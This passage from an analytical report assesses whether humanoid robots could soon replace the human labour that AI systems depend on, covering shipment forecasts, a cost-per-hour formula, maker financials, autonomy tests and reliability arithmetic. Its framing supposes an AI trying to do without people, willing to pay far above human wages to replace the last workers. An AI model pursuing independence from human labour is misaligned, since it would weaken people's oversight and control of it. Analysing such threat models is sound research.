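| Bank of America | World | 90,000 | 1.2 million |

Counterpoint counted over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. To meet its forecast for the year, makers would have to ship 12,000 more in the fourth quarter, fewer than they shipped in the third. To meet Bank of America's forecast, they would have to ship 52,000 more, over three times the third-quarter total. That forecast is almost certainly too high unless the bank uses a much broader definition. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Quarterly Report* (2026) forecast that Chinese shipments would rise by 107% in 2026,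 about half the growth rate Counterpoint projects for the world.

The forecasts for 2030 all assume that growth will slow sharply, even though they are far above today's numbers. Going from 60,000 to 500,000 in four years means doubling every 16 months, and Bank of America's forecast means doubling about every 13 months. Omdia's forecast of 2.6 million a year by 2035 implies a pace similar to Smart Analytics Global's, but sustained for a decade.

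This difference in speed greatly affects whether robots could replace the workers AI needs by 2030. Makers would ship about 1.1 million humanoids between 2026 and 2030 on the Smart Analytics path, and about 2.4 million on Bank of America's. Even if all 2.4 million still worked in 2030, and each did the work of three people by running day and night, they would replace about 7 million workers, while Cotra guessed that AI needs tens of millions. Doubling every six months would instead produce about 17 million humanoids by then. That might be enough if the robots could do the work and companies put them in the right jobs.

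## When does robot work become cheaper than human work?

Companies will put robots into those jobs in large numbers mainly when doing so saves money. Cost parity is the point at which a human-equivalent hour of robot work costs the same as an hour of human work. A human-equivalent hour is the time a robot needs to produce what one person produces in an hour, which is two hours for a robot that works at half a person's pace. Cotra uses "parity" for a different threshold that doesn't depend on prices.

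### Pricing an hour of robot work

Let K be the price of a robot, including installation, L the number of years it lasts and T the hours it works each year. Let M be its yearly maintenance and e the cost of its energy per hour. Supervision costs w × s per robot hour, where w is a supervisor's hourly pay and s is the supervision ratio, the human hours of remote or on-site help per hour of robot work. Finally, let q be the robot's hourly output as a fraction of a person's. A human-equivalent hour then costs

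C = (K ÷ (L × T) + M ÷ T + e + w × s) ÷ q.

An illustrative robot costs $60,000, lasts three years and works 4,000 hours a year at 40% of a person's pace. The purchase price comes to $5.00 per robot hour. Maintenance of $9,000 a year adds $2.25, and energy adds $0.10. If one supervisor paid $30 an hour oversees ten robots, supervision adds $3.00, for a total of $10.35. Dividing by 0.4 gives a cost of about $26 for the work a person does in an hour. If the supervisor can oversee only two robots, supervision adds $15.00 instead, and that cost rises to about $56.

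An employer whose workers cost $30 an hour would therefore save a little with one supervisor per ten robots and lose a lot with one per two. The ratio also affects how many people are needed. To replace 100 people who each work 2,000 hours a year, a factory would need 125 of these robots. It would also need 25 full-time supervisors at one per ten robots. At one per two, it would need 125 supervisors, more than the 100 people the robots replaced.

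Robots save human hours only when s is less than q. If supervisors earn the same hourly wage W as the workers they replace, the robots save money only when

k < W × (q − s),

where k is everything except supervision, or $7.35 an hour in the example. However cheap the hardware becomes, a robot that needs half an hour of help per hour and works at 40% of a person's pace cannot pass this test.

The other inputs are uncertain too. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark that scores delivery robots on their economics, includes an estimate that yearly maintenance of ordinary service robots costs 10–20% of the purchase price. The example uses 15%, but humanoids may cost more to maintain because they need specialized technicians. A robot that works 4,000 hours a year must run for about eleven hours every day. 鈴木's *中国ヒューマノイドロボット産業の最新動向* (2026), a report for Japan's Aichi Prefecture, cites an AgiBot executive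 who said most humanoids run for only two or three hours on a full charge, so an eleven-hour day requires spare batteries or frequent stops to recharge.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which matter most. In the half-price case, the cost of maintenance also halves. In the last case, the robot and its maintenance cost nothing.

| Assumption changed | One supervisor per ten robots | One per two |
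|---|---|---|
| None | $26 | $56 |
| 2,000 hours a year | $44 | $74 |
| Half price | $17 | $47 |
| 80% of human output | $13 | $28 |
| Free robot | $8 | $38 |

With one supervisor per two robots, even a free robot costs more than a $30 worker, but doubling its output brings the cost below $30. Falling hardware prices are therefore a poor guide to when robots will become as cheap as human workers, as long as robots are slow and need a lot of help.

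Trials can easily make both of those numbers look better than they are. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends measuring cost per successful task, including the cost of failed attempts and a share of the cost of training. It also warns that a robot's autonomy is overstated when human effort, such as resets, takeovers and tool changes, is left out. In the formula, failures lower q and human help raises s. If a robot never succeeds at a task, q is zero and the robot can't be competitive at any purchase price.

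### Half as productive, at certain tasks

The best-known figure for q comes from UBTECH, which makes the Walker S2, a full-size humanoid robot for factories. Michael Tam, the company's chief brand officer, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the robot was 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control. UBTECH hoped to reach 80% by 2027, according to *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026), which carried the interview in The Irish Times. People still had to change the robot's hands when it switched tasks, which counts as supervision.

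A company has little reason to understate its own product, so 50% is probably a fair upper limit for early 2026. But the figure is a spokesman's estimate, and productivity can mean output per hour or output per day. A robot that works at 40% of a person's hourly pace for two shifts produces 80% as much as a person does in one. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, similarly suggested that 80% might be enough for factories, since robots take no breaks or holidays. The formula already accounts for longer hours through T, so using a daily figure for q counts them twice.

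UBTECH's newer *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports a different measure, a 75% success rate in the laboratory for loading and unloading materials. If someone has to clear up after one attempt in four, a factory would struggle to have one person watch ten robots.

### Binder's six weeks

Binder's calculation is far more optimistic. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and fully replaces a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

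The illustrative robot takes much longer to pay for itself. It does $12 worth of work an hour (40% of $30) and costs $5.35 an hour to run with one supervisor per ten robots. The remaining $6.65 an hour covers the $60,000 in about 27 months, leaving nine months of profit before the robot wears out. With one supervisor per two robots, it never pays for itself because it costs more to run than its work is worth.

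Price explains only part of the gap. At $30,000, with maintenance also halved, the illustrative robot would still take nearly a year to pay for itself. The rest of the gap comes from Binder's assumptions that the robot matches a person's pace, never stops, and needs neither repairs nor supervision. He is open about the largest of these assumptions. His calculation describes a world in which AI can already do the cognitive work people do and can therefore control a robot competently. He also assumes that makers produce humanoids in the same volumes as cars. Under those conditions, a payback of a few months seems reasonable even after adding maintenance, but the estimate barely applies to the robots on sale in 2026.

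### What humanoids cost to buy and to make

Unitree has published unusually detailed figures because it was preparing to sell shares. The figures come from its prospectus, *招股说明书* (2026), and the cost per robot is total costs divided by units sold.

| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Cost per robot (yuan) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 73,200 | 88% |
| 2024 | 412 | 260,400 | 80,100 | 69% |
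| 2025 | 5,215 | 166,400 | 61,300 | 63% |

At mid-2026 exchange rates, Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of about $24,000 in 2025 and cost about $8,900 to make. The average price fell by 72% in two years, but much of that reflects a change in what Unitree sold. Its first five sales were all full-size H1s, at a time when almost no other company had a humanoid on the market, and Unitree says their price is not comparable with later ones. The smaller and cheaper G1 then became its main model. Unitree also cut prices in 2025 because of competition. Between 2024 and 2025 the average price fell by 36% and the average cost by 23%, so the price drop came partly from a lower profit margin.

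That margin leaves room for large price cuts without any technical progress. Cheaper assembly would help much less, because direct labor made up only 8% of Unitree's cost of sales across all products in 2025, while materials made up 82%. The materials share is higher for humanoids than for its other products. A Unitree humanoid therefore contains at least 50,000 yuan (about $7,300) of materials, and most future savings will have to come from cheaper parts.

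Advertised prices are lower still. The G1 starts at 85,000 yuan, roughly half the average sale price of Unitree's humanoids, so many buyers evidently choose something more expensive than the basic model. In June 2026 Unitree cut the starting price of its small R1 from 39,900 yuan to 29,900, or about $4,300, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges* gives the lower price for a version called the R1 Air, so some of the cut may reflect a simpler robot. A two-armed R1 on a fixed or wheeled base starts at 26,900 yuan, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930* (2026).

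These are mostly prices for research equipment. Research and education are the largest source of Unitree's humanoid revenue, and Gasgoo describes the company's industrial applications as still largely in development and validation. Robots sold for factory work cost far more. UBTECH earned 590.3 million yuan from 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, or about 641,000 yuan each ($95,000 at the exchange rate in KrASIA's *UBTech’s full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* (2026)). A year earlier, it earned roughly 849,000 yuan each from about 45 robots. Both averages include services, so the robots alone cost somewhat less.

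For a $95,000 robot, with maintenance at 15% of the price and one supervisor per ten robots, the formula gives a cost of about $29 per human-equivalent hour if the robot reaches 50% of human output and $49 if it reaches 30%. At 50%, the top of Tam's range, a Walker stacking boxes would cost roughly as much as a worker paid $30 an hour. If UBTECH reached its 80% target, the cost would fall to $18 at the same robot price.

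Rental rates would be a better guide than sale prices, because a rental rate has to cover the robot's wear, repairs and idle time. The rental market is still small. Unitree earned only 1.4% of its 2025 revenue from rentals, technical services and everything else outside its main business.

### Will prices keep falling?

The cost of many manufactured goods falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output, the total number ever made, doubles. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), which applies this pattern to parts for fusion plants, writes it as

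Y = aX^b,

where X is the number of units made so far, Y is the average cost of a unit, a is the cost of the first one and b is a negative number. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^b, so the learning rate, the percentage saved per doubling, is 1 − 2^b. A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about −0.32.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates what humanoid robots would cost if a billion were made each year. It assumes that the cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, the rate for solar panels, and that reaching this scale would take 16.6 doublings. The cost would then fall by 97.5% (0.8^16.6 ≈ 0.025), so a $60,000 robot would cost about $1,500. But nobody has measured the rate for humanoids, and over so many doublings a small difference in the rate greatly changes the final cost. At a rate of 10%, the same robot would still cost about $10,000.

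The learning rate matters less for a nearer milestone, one million humanoids shipped. Makers had shipped about 60,000 by September 2026, so reaching a million would take about four doublings. At a 20% learning rate, the $60,000 robot would then cost about $24,000, and a human-equivalent hour with one supervisor per ten robots would fall from $26 to $15. At 10%, the robot would cost $39,000 and the hour about $20. Both hourly costs are below the $30 for a human worker. With one supervisor per two robots, the robot would not be cheaper than the worker at either learning rate, because making more robots does not by itself reduce the help each one needs.

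Unitree's accounts give a very rough first estimate of the actual learning rate. Its cumulative humanoid sales rose from 417 at the end of 2024 to 5,632 a year later, or about 3.8 doublings. Over the same year, the average cost per robot fell by 23%, after rising between 2023 and 2024. That is a 7% fall per doubling, well below solar's rate. The switch to smaller robots makes this estimate too high, because it would have lowered the average cost even without any learning. But Unitree's humanoids share parts with its four-legged robots, of which it sold 23,037 in 2025. It already had much more experience with those parts than the humanoid count implies, so each doubling of actual experience may have cut costs by more than 7%.

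There isn't yet good evidence of a learning curve for humanoid robots. Better evidence would be the production cost of one model, with the same hands and abilities, over several doublings of cumulative output. The cost for a robot to do what a person does in an hour would be even more useful, since a maker can always lower the price by selling a robot that does less.

### Who is really paying?

Robots can look cheaper than they are when someone other than the customer pays part of the cost. At Unitree, this direct help seems modest. Its tax breaks in 2025 equaled 6% of revenue and 28% of pre-tax profit, though the share of profit would have been about 15% without a large one-off charge for employee shares. Unitree sells its robots for more than twice what they cost to make, so it doesn't need a subsidy to keep its prices low.

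Unitree is an exception, however. Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers' Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* describes it as one of the few profitable Chinese humanoid makers. UBTECH, by contrast, lost 339 million yuan in the first half of 2026. Its gross margin across all its products was 45%, so it was probably not selling robots for less than they cost to build, but its investors were paying for much of the research and marketing behind them.

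Subsidies to buyers may distort the evidence more. Marco Wang of Interact Analysis told the Financial Times that most humanoid deployments in China were in government-sponsored research centers, which he said "doesn't really mean anything about commercial operations". Private buyers can also have reasons other than cost. Tam said that manufacturers were rushing to order the robots for fear of falling behind competitors such as Tesla. *Robotics as an intermediary between AI in code and AI in results* (2026), an article from the industrial trade fair Hannover Messe, infers that manufacturers are buying robots to gain experience and an early lead rather than to get cheaper labor. Rising orders are therefore weak evidence of cost parity, and repeat orders from unsubsidized factories would be much stronger evidence.

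### Cost parity arrives one job at a time

Fixed robot arms can reach cost parity early when the task is narrow. In *Models Matter*, Voigt and Haddadin (2026) taught arms to insert tightly fitting plugs, keys and connectors, then tested the method on four assembly jobs from manufacturing companies. They project that a pair of arms running continuously would produce 150–200% of a person's daily output and up to four times as much per dollar of labor cost. If the arms run for 24 hours and the person works eight, the pair is only half to two thirds as fast as the person, so its higher output comes from the longer hours. The projection doubles the measured output of a single arm, which assumes that two arms would not get in each other's way. Someone also has to set up the workstation, which took between 15 minutes and two days.

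Wages make as much difference as the task. The illustrative robot with one supervisor per ten breaks even at a wage of $24.50 an hour if supervisors earn the same as workers. Where workers cost $6 an hour, everything except supervision would have to cost less than $1.80 per robot hour. Maintenance and energy alone cost $2.35, so a factory there would lose money even if the robots were free. AI's supply chain includes both expensive technicians and poorly paid miners, and mines in low-wage countries could keep employing people long after robots become able to replace them.

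The consultancy Bain expects that robots will probably cost no more than human workers for many kinds of physical work within five years, though it thinks most companies should not yet commit significant capital. The forecast is plausible for routine work in rich countries. The hardware is already cheap enough, but robots still need to reach perhaps 80% of a person's output, and each supervisor needs to be able to handle many robots.

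Cost parity on routine work would give companies a strong reason to replace people and would probably speed up robot production. It would be a useful early sign that AI's dependence on human labor was about to fall, especially if it came in mining, power or chipmaking. But employers would stop replacing people once doing so no longer saved money, and the last few people on each site are the most expensive to replace. An AI trying to do without people would have no reason to stop there. It might pay $500 for a human-equivalent hour of grid repair, if a robot could do the work at all.

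## What physical tasks can robots do without help?

Money helps only with jobs that robots can do. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) judged how well robots could do 14 tasks on their own. They left out machines that follow a fixed script or are controlled remotely by a person, which excludes most industrial robots in use today. For each task, they considered whichever robot did it best, whatever its shape.

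The assessment used four tests to place each task at one of five levels. Reliability covers how often a robot succeeds and how it fails. Speed is measured against a person's. Cost includes operating limits such as battery life. Transfer is a robot's ability to do a learned task with new objects or in new places without retraining.

| Level | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
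| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown some of the skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Robots have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings | Sorting parcels, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
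| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and have proven their economic value | Picking varied items in a warehouse, navigating underwater |

Of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects, only warehouse picking had reached the pilot level or higher. All three navigation tasks had.

### From warehouse picking to flat-pack furniture

Robots pick items well in warehouses because the owner can design the building around them. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, moves items as different as books and bags of candy at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such machines succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Both robots still need people nearby. Vulcan requests help with items it can't handle, and an employee has to bring Stretch to the right container.

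Parcel sorting was less advanced. In an uncut one-hour video, a humanoid made by the Californian company Figure turned parcels to expose their barcodes and moved them between conveyor belts. Figure claimed 95% accuracy, and the robot worked at about a quarter of human speed. At that speed, a robot working 20 hours a day does only as much as a person does in five, though Rivière and Denain think long hours can make up for slowness.

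Robots fold laundry more reliably when the items are uniform. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help, and DYNA's commercial customers accepted 99% of about 200,000 towels folded by its robots. Robots running software from Physical Intelligence, a startup, succeeded 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts but 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans.

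Cable insertion looks nearly solved, except where connectors are hard to reach. One robot plugged in four types of rigid connector without a failure, taking 27 seconds for each. Flexible cables are harder to handle because they twist and sag, but the battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids connect them to battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. Those connectors are easy to reach, but no robot had attempted the full task Rivière and Denain set, which required connecting at least three kinds of cable inside a cramped PC case and having the computer start up.

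Robots had barely begun to assemble furniture. A robot at Berkeley could hold one type of plank in place while a person drove in all the screws.

### Why robots travel better than they handle things

Robots need less precision to travel than to handle objects. A robot can be ten centimeters off course when crossing a room without doing any harm, but not when reaching for a glass. Travel also involves few contact forces, so skills learned in simulation transfer better to the real world. Driverless trucks already haul ore at remote mines. The underwater vehicle Hydrus inspects pipes at depths of up to 300 meters, work that would otherwise require divers or a remotely operated craft.

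Endurance is still a problem. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground, which are common around mines and power lines.

### How robots learn, and why data is scarce

Most of the recent progress in handling objects comes from robot foundation models, neural networks that developers train on broad data before adapting them to particular tasks. A common type, the vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. To teach it a task, a person usually performs the task hundreds of times by controlling the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation. The model learns to predict from the camera images what the person would do next.

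Broad training seems to help. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with models trained for single tasks, in 1,800 real-world runs and 47,000 simulated ones. The broadly trained model did at least as well on nearly every task.

Developers of language models could start with text from the internet, but there is no comparable record of how to move a robot's joints. Recording an hour of demonstrations takes up a person and a robot for an hour, and recordings from one robot may not suit another with different arms. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe, and it succeeded 70% of the time. On a messier version, it succeeded only 40% of the time with 3,000 demonstrations.

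Varied data can matter more than quantity. Physical Intelligence trained *π0.5* (2025) on data from about 104 homes, and in new homes it performed nearly as well as a model trained in those homes. A later version, π0.7, nearly managed to put a sweet potato in an air fryer without training on that task, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Researchers disagree about how far this approach will go. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics called the idea that more data is the answer fundamentally flawed.

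Figure is betting heavily on training its robots with Index, a growing collection of recordings of people going about everyday activities. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of experience every second. That is roughly 50,000 hours a day, and no robot is needed to collect it.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

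In September 2026 Figure rented 30 homes around San Francisco to test Helix 2.5, the latest version of its robots' control software. Figure had trained the software elsewhere for each of the three chores in the test, so its chief executive's announcement that the robots were working there "without any new training" (Adcock, 2026) was true only of the homes and the objects in them.

极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) gives the results of 140 trials of a robot on each of three chores. The robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, fold four towels and place them in a basket, or make a bed to a set standard. A trial counted as a failure if the robot ran out of time or a person stepped in for safety. The robot succeeded in 67% of the bed trials, 62% of the towel trials and 40% of the toy trials, or 237 of the 420 trials overall (56%).

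An otherwise identical system that had not learned from Index succeeded about 9% of the time. None of the chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, and the evaluation was blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Figure ran the test itself, but a controlled comparison with published failures is much better evidence than a video. The result suggests that a robot can use recordings of people to learn how to cope with places it has never seen.

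Figure also claims to have found a scaling law, a regular improvement as data grows. It trained models on four amounts of Index data, each double the last. With every doubling, the model made smaller errors in predicting the robot's next movement, and the first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. But three doublings are limited evidence, and the robot may not finish proportionally more chores as its prediction errors shrink.

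Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing competing humanoid systems, argued that the results prove imitation learning can't generalize, because a system that generalizes would work everywhere, every time. That standard is too strict, since going from 9% to 56% in unfamiliar homes is transfer in any ordinary sense. Tony Zhao, whose company Sunday Robotics is developing a rival home robot, made the better objection that useful work also requires reliability, and Figure's robot had failed 183 times.

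### Why 99% is not enough

Small failure rates add up over a long task. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing is

P = pⁿ.

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time. A robot that attempted fifty of these tasks a day at 99% per step would leave about nine unfinished, so someone would have to be nearby to deal with them.

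By the same arithmetic, Figure's 62% success rate on four-towel sets corresponds to about 89% per towel. Sunday Robotics reported that its system folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%, which would give about 96% for a set of four. The comparison is rough, because Sunday's robot folded clothes rather than towels and Figure's also had to fill a basket, but Sunday seems to be well ahead on reliability.

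A robot that finishes 40% of the toy sets has a success rate of about 94% per toy, or one failure in 16. To finish 90% of the sets, it could fail with only about one toy in 130. A company could therefore truthfully report that its robot handles 94% of objects correctly even if the robot leaves most rooms untidy.

Long demonstrations are hard to interpret for the same reason. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in 61 actions. A robot that was 99% reliable at each action would complete all 61 about 54% of the time, so a few attempts would probably be enough to record a perfect run. The Decoder noted that Figure did not disclose error rates or the number of attempts.

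The formula underestimates how often robots succeed when they can recover from mistakes. If a robot notices and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, a 99% success rate per step becomes 99.9%. Helix 2.5 does some of this by stepping back and changing its stance when it can't reach properly. Recovery helps much less when the first mistake breaks something, such as a connector pin or a silicon wafer.

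### What outside tests have found

Stanford University's AI Index found that robots failed roughly 88% of household tasks (Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*). Figure's 44% failure rate is consistent with this because Figure chose three chores and trained its robot for each.

Scores also fall when conditions differ from those in training. *X2Real* (2026), a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, found this for all four policies (the programs that turn what a robot senses into movement) it tested. The benchmark developers' own policy fell from 53.9% to 34.3%. Another policy, DreamZero, completed under 5% of the tasks even in familiar conditions, though it scored 34 out of 100 for partial progress. A robot that gets a third of the way through a job may look promising in the laboratory, but it doesn't save an employer anything.

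According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), moving the camera or changing the starting positions of the robot and objects usually hurts performance more than changing the lighting or background. A factory can keep cameras and starting positions fixed, which isn't possible for a repair crew called to a broken transformer.

Testing on real robots is expensive because someone has to put everything back after each attempt. *RoboDojo* (2026) gave each of ten policies 180 trials across 18 real tasks, and had expert teleoperators attempt the same tasks with the same robots. If an expert succeeds where the policy fails, the robot's body is probably capable of the task. Popular benchmarks also attract cheating. RoboArena relies on volunteers to compare pairs of policies, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*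 describes teams that signed up as evaluators but often left their assigned evaluations unfinished.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that was not built for robots, and an employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the painting as astonishingly good by the fifth attempt. Astra looked through a camera and decided where the arm should go, while simpler software worked out the joint movements.

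Precise contact was much harder for Astra. It put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). It is also too slow for some kinds of control. When it had to direct a four-legged robot's walking 50 times a second, the robot kept going for only five seconds.

XDOF, a company that supplies robotics infrastructure, tests models on 16 real tasks for a pair of robot arms, with 30 attempts at each. The average success rate rose from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model could spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. XDOF expects models to master the whole benchmark soon.

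This supports Cotra's view that general progress in AI will carry over to robots, although two results are too few to establish a trend. The failure rate fell less sharply, from 80% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests this transfer more directly. Each language model practices a task five times with a simulated humanoid, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes.

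Language models could also supervise faster robot software. Anthropic found that newer language models were better at recognizing when this software, a vision-language-action model, was about to fail. Their supervision still slightly reduced performance on tasks the software could already do, but the strongest language models helped with tasks it couldn't do alone.

### Does a robot need a sense of touch?

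Rodney Brooks, who cofounded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks that training of this kind will fail. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, he argues that the billions going into humanoids will not make them dexterous. A person's hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, which Fortune (2026) describes as densest toward the fingertips. Video of a person tightening a nut shows where the fingers go but does not record how hard they press or when the thread starts to catch, so on Brooks's view robots cannot learn these things from any amount of video.

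Cameras may be able to replace touch more often than people expect. One designer of difficult tasks for humanoid robots included using a key and spreading peanut butter because he thought they would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both within months using only cameras. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer said he had "wildly underestimated" robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch. However, Physical Intelligence's robots had an average success rate of only about 52% on the challenges. The robot using the key took five times as long as a person and had probably trained on the same locks used in the test.

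Robots can also have touch sensors. Fingertip sensors on the Figure 03 detect forces as small as three grams, and cameras in its palms let it see objects that its hands would otherwise hide. The touch sensors are far cruder than skin, but many jobs don't require skin's sensitivity. The Vulcan robot, for example, adjusts its grip for fragile items without anything resembling a human hand.

Redesigned equipment, such as the replaceable modules Binder proposed, would also reduce the need for dexterity. This is the most convincing reply to Brooks's objection for new data centers and factories. The objection is stronger for old plants, where a technician may have to reach behind a pipe and loosen a rusted bolt by feel. Astra succeeded with the puzzle piece in two of 20 attempts, which suggests that contact can be difficult even when it is visible, but its successor's progress suggests this limit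 may not be permanent.

### The jobs that keep AI running

To do without people, an AI would need robots that could repair equipment, run cables, put up buildings and maintain the machines in chip factories. The ability to handle towels would matter little. Rivière and Denain assessed only one of the necessary tasks, cabling, and no robot had attempted their full version of it.

They did not assess a construction task. They noted that specialized robots already handle individual steps such as demolition, bricklaying and surveying, but building sites change constantly and crews can't arrange them around a robot. The furniture task, which was at the lowest level, has some of the same requirements as construction, including tools, varied parts and a long sequence of steps.

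None of the 14 tasks was a repair. Drones can already inspect boilers, cooling towers and mine shafts, so robots may be able to find many faults long before they can fix them. Repairs severely test a robot's ability to apply its skills to new situations, because breakdowns differ and a company can't easily collect hundreds of demonstrations of a rare one. Maintaining chipmaking tools also requires precision, and a careless repair could disable a very expensive machine.

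Rivière and Denain chose tasks partly because there were enough demonstrations to judge them. Their list does not include repair, which is weak evidence that few robots had tried it in public. Developers have good reasons to begin with housework, since the market is large and a ruined towel costs almost nothing. Some of the skills may carry over to repair, because a robot that can handle cloth has practice with things that bend, as cables do.

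A more useful test would give a robot an unfamiliar, faulty server, pump or circuit breaker and ask it to find and replace the failed part. The testers would need to record every minute of human help, including setup time, and any damage the robot caused. They would also have to run the equipment afterward long enough to see whether the repair lasted.

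## Are humanoid robots doing paid work or mostly being demonstrated?

Until someone runs tests like that, the best public evidence that robots do useful work comes from the customers who pay for them. There is little such evidence for humanoids. Most humanoids shipped so far entertain visitors, help researchers or record training data. A few thousand have gone to factories and warehouses, but companies rarely disclose how much work the robots do there.

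### From a video to an empty post

Evidence of useful work is more convincing when it is harder to stage. A customer's continued payments are therefore better evidence than a video, because a company can film a robot until one attempt succeeds but would struggle to keep a customer paying for a useless machine.

| Evidence | What it would show | Document that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Edited video | The robot succeeded at least once | The uncut recording and the number of attempts |
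| Live demonstration | The robot can keep working while people watch | An unedited recording and a log of all human help |
| Pilot | A customer let the robot try real work | The customer's statement of the site, task, dates and number of robots |
| Paid contract | A customer thought the robot was worth paying for | Revenue in audited accounts, with any ties between buyer and seller |
| Repeat order | The customer wanted more after seeing the results | A second contract, confirmed by the customer |
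| Post no longer staffed | The work continues without a person | Payroll and shift records from before and after, including supervisors |

A paid contract does not show that a robot has replaced anyone, because the customer may keep the same staff to watch over it. Only the last row would show a fall in the human labor still needed.

### What buyers use humanoids for

About 10% of the humanoids made in 2025, or roughly 2,000 robots, went into real-world applications, according to Interact Analysis, up from dozens in 2024. Most worked in small trials that depended on government subsidies, strategic investments or business ties between maker and customer. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, told Bloomberg the number actually working was in the low thousands.

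Counterpoint Research estimates that 13% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, or about 4,000 robots combined. Another 19% went to service and guidance, such as helping customers in shops. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and data production.

Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, puts "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%. The two firms could be describing much the same robots. Manufacturing, logistics and service add up to only 37% in Counterpoint's figures, but many of the remaining robots also bring in revenue. AgiBot's small X2, for example, is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for performances. If "commercial" covers any business customer, it includes robots used for performances and those that companies buy to record training data.

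Classifying robots by location can also cause confusion. Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, estimates that about half of Chinese demand comes from factories, 30% from government and private programs, and 20% from exhibitions and demonstrations. Fang could count a robot that records training data in a car plant as a factory robot, while Counterpoint could count it as a data-production robot.

The lower figures are a better guide to AI's dependence on people, because a robot reduces that dependence only if it takes over a job. Even these figures may be too high, because some of the robots in Counterpoint's service category may be there partly for training. Counterpoint describes shops, including unmanned pharmacies, as important places to train robots.

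The two firms' forecasts also differ. Counterpoint expects service and industrial uses to overtake entertainment and research within five years. Interact Analysis does not expect humanoids to take off commercially across several fields until after 2032, because robots can't yet work alone, handle several tasks and pay for themselves all at the same time. Both could be right if companies keep buying robots for factories before the robots save them money. China's government is encouraging such purchases and aims to be able to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026.

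### Digit's accounts

The best financial evidence comes from Agility Robotics, an Oregon company whose humanoid, Digit, moves plastic boxes in warehouses. Agility published its accounts to list on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and 智东西's *开盘大涨近80%！美国人形机器人第一股来了* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Period | Sales | Cost of goods sold | Gross loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $310,000 | $463,000 | $153,000 |
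| 2025 | $1,782,000 | $4,473,000 | $2,691,000 |
| First half of 2026 | $174,000 | $3,889,000 | $3,715,000 |

Agility attributes the drop in sales to one-off robot sales that brought in $500,000 in 2025. Without them, 2025 sales would still have averaged about $640,000 per half-year, nearly four times sales in the first half of 2026, so the one-off sales probably explain only part of the drop.

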